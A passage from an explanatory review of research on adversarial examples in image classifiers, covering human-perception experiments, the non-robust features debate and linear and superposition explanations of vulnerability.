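Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own with fooling images, each with 200 people recruited online. They suspected that people had been ruling out labels by some obvious feature such as colour. For example, one pattern contains a glowing orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that goes with glowing orange. They took ten such patterns and offered four labels for each. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time (chance is 25%). With alternatives that shared the feature, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, they chose it 28.5% of the time. The network gave its own label over 99% confidence with all thousand ImageNet labels available.

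The harder labels do show a difference between people and the network, but they don't give the true level of agreement either. The experimenters chose them by eye to resemble the pattern, which lowers agreement, much as random labels raise it. Agreement can even fall below chance if the chosen labels fit the pattern better than the network's own label does.

The second experiment kept the labels random and changed the images. An evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each label, and a separate group of 100 people picked the patterns that looked most and least like the labelled object. Agreement with the network's labels was far above chance for the most similar patterns and significantly below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. So even within a single category, the network's confidence poorly predicted what people could see.

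Agreement also depended on the source of the pattern. In the third experiment, people chose from ten labels, so chance was 10%. They matched the network on 26% of patterns made for ImageNet networks but on only about 10% of those made for networks that read digits. In the fourth, the researchers generated new static-like images with a gradient attack that started from random pixels. People saw three of these images at a time, next to photographs of the target class, and had to say which of the three contained that class. They performed at chance overall, and no individual image was chosen correctly more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone had found that people could match static-like patterns to labels, but that ability evidently doesn't extend to images made with this attack.

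In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues addressed the objection that images made to fool one network sometimes fail on other networks as well as on people. They selected 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People still chose that label slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were hard, though well above chance when the alternatives were random. This is some evidence of a gap between networks as a group and people, but the ten networks were all convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, and they may agree with one another partly because they are so similar.

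These experiments weaken the claim that people can interpret fooling images the way networks do. They don't test whether a faint perturbation shifts a person's judgement of an ordinary photograph. Someone who recognizes nothing in an image of static may still respond to a pattern that changes the edges of a real object.

### Two copies of one photograph

When someone looks at a perturbed photograph of a dog and is asked what it shows, the dog determines the answer and hides any weaker influence from the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues had reduced the dog's influence by showing the photograph very briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues cancelled it out by showing two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asking a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The object is the same in both copies, so it can't favour either one. The pictures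 stayed on the screen until the person answered.

This let the team test much smaller perturbations, with ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, on pictures 256 pixels square. They computed the perturbations on six networks together. Participants were online and could sit at any distance or angle from their screens, so the perturbations also had to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Each person judged 104 pairs, including eight with an obvious answer to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.

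The first of the three main experiments with pairs had 389 participants. In the cat version, both copies showed a cat, but the attack had pushed one towards "cat" and the other away from it. Asked which copy looked more cat-like, people agreed with the networks 53% to 55% of the time (95% confidence intervals across the four perturbation budgets; chance is 50%). However, an attack might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.

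To deal with that, the second experiment used photographs that didn't show the target class. One copy of each had a perturbation towards that class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The 396 participants chose the targeted copy 55% to 57% of the time. Flipping preserves the pattern's size and texture but not necessarily how noticeable it is against the picture, and a check confirmed that people found the targeted copies more distorted. Further analysis indicated that this wasn't why they chose them.

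The third experiment has the tightest control. Another 389 people saw pairs of images such as two copies of an omelette photo, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper, stranger or less damaged copy would choose the same one for both questions, be right once and wrong once, and score 50%. People scored 55% to 57%, so their choices depended partly on the question, which loss of image quality can't explain.

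The bias grew with the perturbation budget and was stronger for some classes than others, but it was present for every class in all three experiments. It was detectable even at ε = 2, half the ImageNet budget on the standard robustness leaderboard, though the effect was small (Cohen's d of about 0.2). In the experiment with two questions, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at ε = 2.

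### Why networks can predict these choices at all

The team also tested whether the effect depended on the design of the attacked network. Convolutional networks build up their representation of an image from small neighbourhoods, somewhat as the early visual cortex does. Self-attention networks cut the image into patches and let each patch interact with all the others, which has no obvious counterpart in the visual pathway. Perturbations made with convolutional networks biased people by 1.5 percentage points and those made with self-attention networks by 2.5, but the difference was not statistically reliable. When people chose directly between copies made with the two designs, at ε = 16, they clearly favoured the self-attention copies as looking more like the target (d = 0.91).

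Those perturbations followed the contours of the original picture more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation contained stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). This fits with Elsayed and colleagues' informal observation that their perturbations often broke up or sharpened edges. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities of natural images, and that the networks' rough resemblance to the anatomy of the brain is not the main reason for the overlap. The comparison of network designs supports the conclusion about anatomy fairly well, but the one about statistical regularities is more of a hypothesis, because the study did not manipulate those regularities separately.

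### What a forced choice measures

People who pick the "cat" omelette do not see a cat in it. Neither picture looks anything like one, and the original object is still clearly visible. In their plain-language account of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) reported that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They had to choose one anyway, and over thousands of answers their choices leaned one way.

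Psychologists use forced choice because people can act on signals too weak for them to notice or trust. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue from experiments with adversarial speech that people can't explicitly report much of what they perceive. Asking them what they hear can therefore make people and machines seem less alike than they are. But the sensitivity of forced choice also makes its results easy to overstate. It can detect a two-point lean in people's choices even if nobody mistook one object for another.

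Zhou and Firestone made a similar distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, but a classifier must always return a label, so its output can't show the difference.

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, and people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. So people keep their answer under small perturbations when asked what a picture shows, although their answers shift slightly when they are asked which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like something else. The usual argument from adversarial examples requires only that people keep their answer about what the picture shows, so these experiments don't refute it. They do rule out the stronger assumption that the perturbation is meaningless noise to a human visual system.

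### Could people simply see the changes?

At ε = 32 they could, which invites two objections. The first is that the perturbation might have turned the picture into a legitimate picture of the other class, so answering "cat" to an altered dog would not be a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues replied that viewers with no time limit generally kept the original label. This is a reasonable reply for most of the pictures, but they acknowledged that studies of people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

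The other objection is that visible marks let people work out an answer. Someone who notices a furry texture on an omelette can reason that the experimenter wants "cat" without seeing the image as the network does. This objection is strongest for Zhou and Firestone's experiments, which invited people to reason about a machine, but it also applies to pairs of pictures at ε = 16. It is much less plausible at ε = 2, where people felt they were guessing. Veerabadran and colleagues also used a standard measure of change in image structure to judge how conspicuous the perturbations were, and found no evidence that more conspicuous ones had more influence.

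Keeping pixel changes small doesn't guarantee that people can't see them, however. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested the visibility of its smallest perturbations separately, in a pilot experiment on telling images apart. Researchers who skip such a test may wrongly assume that their attacks are invisible. Fazlija (2025) tested six attacks that have no fixed limit on pixel changes, three that alter colours and three that use image-generating models. In tests with 346 participants, none of the six produced imperceptible images.

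Limited visibility might also explain why people resist some attacks. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known panda picture, even in a forced choice, and suggested that the limits of the eye might be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many attacks fool networks with changes that people see and ignore, such as altered colours or an object in an unusual pose. Moreover, a single algorithm had produced both the fooling images that people could partly read and those they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the unreadable ones depended on detail too fine for the eye. The results at ε = 2 also count against the eye's limits as the full explanation, because they show that people pick up some of the signal in a perturbation that small. However, those perturbations had to work even after rotation and resizing, which the panda's did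 not, so they may have been easier for people to pick up.

### How large the remaining difference is

Veerabadran and colleagues ran the two-question comparison on a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. At ε = 2, the network's answers matched the perturbation on 85.3% of trials, against 52% for people. Chance is 50%, so the network was 35.3 points above chance and people were 2 points above. As a rough interpretation, if the perturbation determined a share p of the choices and the rest were coin flips, (1 + p)/2 of the answers would match it, which makes p about 71% for the network and 4% for people. A weak influence on every choice, mostly masked by other variation, would also produce the 52%.

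Inattention can't account for much of this gap. If attentive people behaved like the network, an overall score of 52% would mean that participants guessed at random on about 94% of trials, and people that careless would have failed the checks. The gap still calls for caution because the test network was probably much more like the six attacked networks than a human brain is, and perturbations transfer best between similar systems.

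People and networks also differ in which images affect them most. Across the three main experiments, the size of the human bias for an image had a correlation of between 0.13 and 0.29 with the bias of a network not used to make the perturbations. The network's response therefore predicts only a little of the variation in people's responses, although noise in the scores for single images lowers these correlations.

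The evidence on ordinary photographs is narrow because the 2018 and 2023 studies share several authors and much of their method. Later work has mostly extended the comparison to robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks do change people's answers, even without the time pressure that Elsayed and colleagues needed. But it used tiny CIFAR-10 images and attacks that targeted the best robust networks. Reznik and colleagues have since avoided the dispute over alternative labels. Each of their 60 participants chose between two networks' labels for 168 images built to make those networks confidently disagree, so the competing label did not depend on chance or the experimenters' judgment.

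*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* provides independent support for a small effect. It found that people's category judgements are highly stable under small perturbations made with standard networks, but that perturbations of similar size made with robust networks disrupt those judgements strongly. The two-point lean at ε = 2 therefore measures how well one kind of perturbation carries over from standard networks to people, not the limit of human sensitivity to small changes in an image.

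## Are networks using real patterns that people do not see?

The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested swayed a network far more often than they swayed people, so the network was evidently responding to something in those faint changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks respond to real patterns in photographs that people don't notice but that help predict the labels of new images. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it will use any pattern that predicts them, and a faint texture can be as useful as ears or a tail. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by altering the texture and leaving the ears alone.

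### What makes a feature useful or robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a single number, scaled so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. For simplicity they take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the correct class. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

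E[inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose a measure of fine texture is 0.1 for every dog and −0.1 for every truck. Dividing it by 0.1 gives a feature that is 1 for dogs and −1 for trucks, so E[y · f(x)] = 1, the highest value possible. If an allowed perturbation can shift the texture measure by 0.4 in either direction, it can shift the feature by 4, and the average under attack is 1 − 4 = −3. A measure of outline might also be 1 for dogs and −1 for trucks, but if the same perturbations can shift it by only 0.1, its average under attack is 0.9. Standard training does not favor the outline over the texture, because E[y · f(x)] is 1 for both when the images are not perturbed.

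Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical case in which even the best possible classifier is fragile. Each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, and the two clouds have the same shape but opposite centres. If the measurements vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose dogs average +1 for outline and +0.1 for texture, the other class averages −1 and −0.1, and the standard deviations are 1 for outline and 0.05 for texture. The weights are then 1 / 1² = 1 for outline and 0.1 / 0.05² = 40 for texture. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, but lowering its texture by 0.2 brings the score to 1 − 4 = −3, so it is misclassified. Texture gets its large weight because it separates the classes better than outline does, not because training went wrong. In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as overstating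 how much each measurement varies, which cuts the weight on texture the most.

### Rebuilding the training images

To test their account on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. They couldn't edit features directly, so they used a robust network to rebuild the images. For each training image, they picked a second one at random and changed it over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise the Euclidean distance between the two images' representations in the robust network's last layer before the readout. They gave the rebuilt image the first image's label. Because they had picked the second image without regard to that label, anything left over from it should not help to predict the label.

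They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without showing it any attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
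| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to shift by about 2.3 brightness levels. Ordinary training on the changed images produced a fairly robust network, though it was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Since the network's design and the training procedure were the same as before, this result counts against explaining adversarial examples by the design or the procedure alone.

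The control also helps to show whether the fault is in the representation or the readout. To a person, images rebuilt from a standard network mostly look like the images they started from, so a picture labeled "dog" might look like a ship. Yet the network's last layer represents that picture in almost the same way as a real photograph of a dog. The match is only approximate, but it leaves a readout little information for telling the two apart, so at least part of the divergence from human vision must be in the representation itself.

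### Learning from the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list. They perturbed the image until a standard network assigned it to the target class, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and then labeled it as that class. A person would see ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Under the fixed rule, for example, every bird is labeled "cat" and every cat is labeled "deer".

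They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, using an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
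| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size, so random guessing would score 10%. The classes in Restricted ImageNet are uneven, with dogs accounting for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes it includes.

Under the fixed rule, the new network learned the label "cat" entirely from perturbed pictures of birds, while pictures of cats were labelled "deer". A person who learned the labels from this training set would therefore call a clean photograph of a cat "deer". Yet the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the clean test images, and the label such a person would give for only 16.2%. If the perturbations had been noise, or quirks of the one network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, they would have taught the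 new network nothing about real cats. The perturbations that made the attacked network classify birds as cats must have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain.

Another control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, they could no longer reverse the hidden patterns, and the new network learned from the visible content instead. It gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images and the correct one for 5.8%. The main result also doesn't depend on peculiarities of one test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks from the main experiment were 55% accurate when trained with random labels and 44% accurate when trained with the fixed rule.

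The fixed rule matters because random labels could let a network learn from visible features, a possibility Gabriel Goh investigated in a comment on the paper. Suppose a visible, robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but the attack raises it slightly in images labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in those labelled "dog". A network could learn the correct rule from these small differences. Under the fixed rule, visible features indicate the wrong label, and the shift is too small to reverse them. This leakage may explain why random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy when the perturbations came from a robust network. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random labels, although it is lower.

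### Why one perturbation fools several networks

The account may also explain transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that some perturbations fooled two networks with no training images in common. If non-robust features are present in the photographs themselves, both networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature will mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained a network of each design on images perturbed to fool ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with labels shifted by the fixed rule. Some designs then classified clean test photographs more accurately than others. With standard training, the designs that did best on this test were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The account predicts this result, but five designs is a small sample.

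### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper from several research groups. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even commentators who began as sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings. The commentators disagreed about what the findings meant.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. Besides the target network f, he trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbed image x that made this sum small:

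L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

L is the loss, t the target class and y the correct label. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. Nakkiran then checked whether the examples fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools a new network | Correct labels after training on the examples | Shifted labels after training on the examples |
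|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network at least 98% of the time, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean photographs. It learned to assign the shifted labels based on the visible content. With ordinary attacks under the ℓ∞ budget, the new network also followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. How strongly a network relies on the hidden patterns rather than the visible content therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

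Nakkiran also showed that networks can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns to learn. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can classify the images correctly despite changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network was robust after one pass through the training images, but after it had been trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, it misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

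In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing every bug in a network would not remove its vulnerability. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. This reply is fair, but it means the original paper's title can't be read as a claim about all adversarial examples. If some come from useful features and others from bugs, it matters how common each kind is.

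In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how many adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than patterns that other networks also use. They attacked a network and measured how far each perturbation moved the average output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If the output moved by less than a tenth of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes, the perturbation had probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, such examples made up 39.6% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all the examples that an ordinary attack finds rely at least partly on patterns that other networks also use. The measure assumes that whatever similar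 networks share comes from the data, which may not always be true.

Crawford and colleagues also tried a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At 3/255, the method reduced the share of examples based on quirks from 39.6% to 16.2%, but raised robust accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The network was still vulnerable with many of the bugs gone, which is close to what the original team had predicted.

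### What counts as a feature

Other comments concerned the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for concrete cases in the simplest setting, features that are weighted sums of pixel values. For such a feature, with weights a, the average under attack splits into two parts:

usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The subtracted part is the perturbation budget ε multiplied by how far a unit of perturbation can shift the weighted sum, then divided by how much that sum varies across ordinary images. A pattern that varies little across ordinary images is therefore easy to reverse.

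Goh examined the main directions along which the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10 vary. Finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and non-robust. However, he could build useful, non-robust features in two ways. One was to add up many non-robust patterns, each of which weakly predicts the label, into a sum that predicts it well. This is closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The mixture predicts the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it through its useless part. It meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature without containing any hidden pattern that predicts the label.

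Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. With shifted labels, the attack would reverse only the useless part of a mixture, leaving the robust part tied to the wrong label. A network trained on such images would fail on clean photographs, but theirs succeeded. Goh had made the same point. Nakkiran went further and called the definition "vacuous", because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. The case for hidden patterns therefore depends on the experiments rather than the definition.

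Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network might simply be learning to copy the old one from its answers, even the wrong ones. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying would help on clean photographs only if the copied features were useful there. In their example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label would learn the same association. This would help it on real photographs of frogs, because frogs often appear against green.

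### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. A meaningless mark planted in every picture of a dog would also predict "dog". They proposed that a real feature should be useful under several kinds of training. Besides ordinary training on labels, they tried three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

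Li and colleagues trained networks by four methods on images rebuilt to hold only robust or only non-robust features, then froze the representations and fitted a simple readout to predict the labels. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on labels transferred well to other designs trained on labels, but poorly to networks trained by other methods, even those with the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

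Buckner had recommended placing more trust in patterns that recur across many methods of analysis, and non-robust features do badly by that standard. But the original account doesn't depend on their meeting it. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that these features predict the labels of new photographs, which Li and colleagues don't dispute. Similarly, the colour of a book's spine might really predict its publisher even if it were useless for guessing a missing word. If non-robust features are useful mainly to a system that learns from labels, that may also help explain why people, who learn to see largely without labels, make little use of these features.

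Li and colleagues also retested the robustness that comes from training on rebuilt images. Using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they measured a robust accuracy of 18.93%, close to the original 21.85%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows a larger total change, their best reported accuracy was 12.37%. They suggested that the images alone can't explain the vulnerability.

Crawford and colleagues found a different reason for this weakness. Their network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the robust network used as the filter. But about 90% of the successful attacks on it altered patterns that similar networks shared, so non-robust features had evidently come back. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are built from many non-robust ones, so ordinary training on rebuilt images can pick up the non-robust ones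 again. In their view, a set of images doesn't fix which features a network learns, because features also depend on how the network processes the images. That leaves some room for Buckner's suggestion that these patterns might be processing artefacts.

### Tests on medical images and unaltered photographs

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and got similar accuracies, 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to five sets of medical images, including CT, X-ray and ultrasound. A network trained only on perturbed images with random target labels reached 59.24% on a nine-class set of tissue images (11% by guessing) and 81.62% on chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia (50% by guessing). Because the study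 used only random labels, some of this accuracy may come from leakage of visible features.

They also compared standard and robust networks on images that had been blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. On clean tissue images, the standard network scored 88.55% and the robust one 76.08%. On degraded versions, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the robust one to 45.78%. The non-robust features helped only when the test images closely resembled the training images.

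Non-robust features can also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust version on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The standard network alone was right on 10.00% of the images, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. They attribute the standard network's errors on the 4.28% largely to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. When they removed fine detail from those images, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Part of that recovery is to be expected, because they had selected images that the standard network got wrong, and almost any change would correct a few of its answers. Trimming 2% from the edges of every image moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of this group and 873 others in. Which particular images are in the group therefore means little,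 but the standard network is still right alone more often than the robust one, as expected if non-robust features predict labels more often than they mislead.

### Different patterns, not false ones

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a standard network that labels a perturbed photograph of a dog as a truck has learned patterns that really do go with dogs and trucks in photographs, and the attacker has replaced the dog patterns with truck patterns. The network and a person would then differ in which real patterns they use. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because it is people who decide that a change of two brightness levels should not matter.

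If networks use real patterns that people do not see, that would be a real difference in representation, which counts against treating adversarial errors as incidental. But the difference isn't necessarily inherent to deep networks, since the same network design became more robust when the training images changed. The evidence fits best with the view that the difference comes from how people usually train networks, by rewarding only correct labels.

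However, a pattern can be true of the data without being true of dogs. The experiments show that the patterns carry over to new photographs collected in much the same way. They don't show whether a pattern comes from the animal, the camera or the way someone chose the pictures, and the medical results suggest that many such patterns don't hold when conditions change. The experiments also don't identify the mechanism inside the network that makes it so sensitive to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

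## What inside a network lets a small change alter its answer?

Even if an attack works by reversing useful but fragile patterns, the network's layers must still turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the output. Researchers have proposed that the network's weighted sums add up many tiny effects, that its features overlap and so interfere with one another, and that the set of images it classifies as cats is so spread out that almost every image lies close to it.

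### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a weighted sum is enough to cause the problem if it has enough inputs. Suppose a unit adds up all 150,528 values of a large colour photograph, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each value by 4/255, or about 0.016. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the effects push the sum the same way, and it moves by

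ε · m · n = 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 23.6,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically moves by ε · m · √n, or about 0.06. The matched change is therefore √n, or 388, times as effective, although both versions alter every value by the same amount. This fits the early finding that random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation.

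Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture. The unit responds to whatever matches its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

Whether 23.6 is a large shift depends on how much the sum varies from one photograph to another. Engineers usually start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With weights of that size, the matched shift is ε√n, which is 6.1 for the large photograph and 0.87 for a 32 × 32 one. It still grows with the size of the image, but more slowly. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit receives input from only part of the photograph. So the argument applies to such a network only to the extent that its final scores respond almost linearly to small changes in the image, in which case the gradient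 takes the place of the weights.

The best evidence for this account is that very simple models fail too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the ordinary digits and on 99% of the digits after a matched change of 0.25 per pixel. A person looking at the added pattern would see no connection to 3s or 7s. So adversarial examples don't require depth, or the extreme non-linearity that researchers had first suspected. On this view, deep networks are vulnerable because of their nearly linear parts.

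Training a network on changes with random signs evidently does little to help it resist changes with matched signs. In a control experiment, a network trained on digits with random noise of the full permitted size still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

But the linear account can't be complete. If a network were exactly linear, no attack within an ℓ∞ budget could do better than one gradient-sign step. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps work better, so the network's response must also curve over these short distances. And although the linear account explains why a matched pattern has a large effect, it doesn't explain why training produces weights that match patterns people ignore.

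The arithmetic would apply to a brain to the extent that its neurons add up their inputs. For a neuron with 10,000 equally weighted inputs, a perfectly matched change would have 100 times the effect of a random change of the same size. Noise in the brain offers limited protection. If the noise is independent across inputs, it mostly cancels in the sum, so a matched shift only a hundredth as large as the noise in each input would move the sum as much as all the noise together. But neurons also saturate and adjust to the overall level of activity, and the eye blurs fine patterns before they reach the cortex. Goodfellow and colleagues tested only artificial networks, so their results don't show how much these features of the brain and eye would reduce the effect.

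### Features that overlap

The superposition account offers a reason why a network might respond to patterns that seem irrelevant. It assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in its activity. The whole representation is then a sum,

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ,

where each f is a direction of length 1 and each a is the strength of that feature in the image. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and this is superposition. It is common at the output of image networks. The 18-layer network ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using a representation with 512 dimensions.

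To measure feature j, a later layer can project the representation onto the direction of that feature:

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ).

The added sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one photograph. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target direction by 0.1, and a photograph contains three of them at strength 1. They add 0.3 to the target's reading. A unit that subtracts 0.3 and replaces negative results with zero removes this interference. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading. The unit can't subtract that much without losing genuine signals, so it responds as if the target feature were in the photograph.

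How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on which norm limits the change. Suppose each of these features has its own input value. If no value can change by more than 0.1, the attacker can raise the target's reading by 0.1 without overlap and by 1.1 with it. If the limit is on the ℓ2 size of the whole change instead, the overlap increases the largest possible effect by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, because the changes to all 101 inputs count toward the same limit.

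In this account, a pattern's fragility depends on how the network represents it, whereas the non-robust features account treats fragility as a property of the pattern itself. The same pattern could be fragile in a network where its representation overlaps the directions that matter for the answer, but robust in a network that represents it at right angles to them.

### Superposition in toy models

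Gorton and Lewis (2025) offered four lines of evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, one of them theoretical. They argued that superposition can explain several known facts about adversarial examples. On their account, perturbations look like noise because the attack activates many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They also suggested that networks can learn real classes from perturbed images with the wrong labels because the perturbations contain combinations of features that are also useful in ordinary images.

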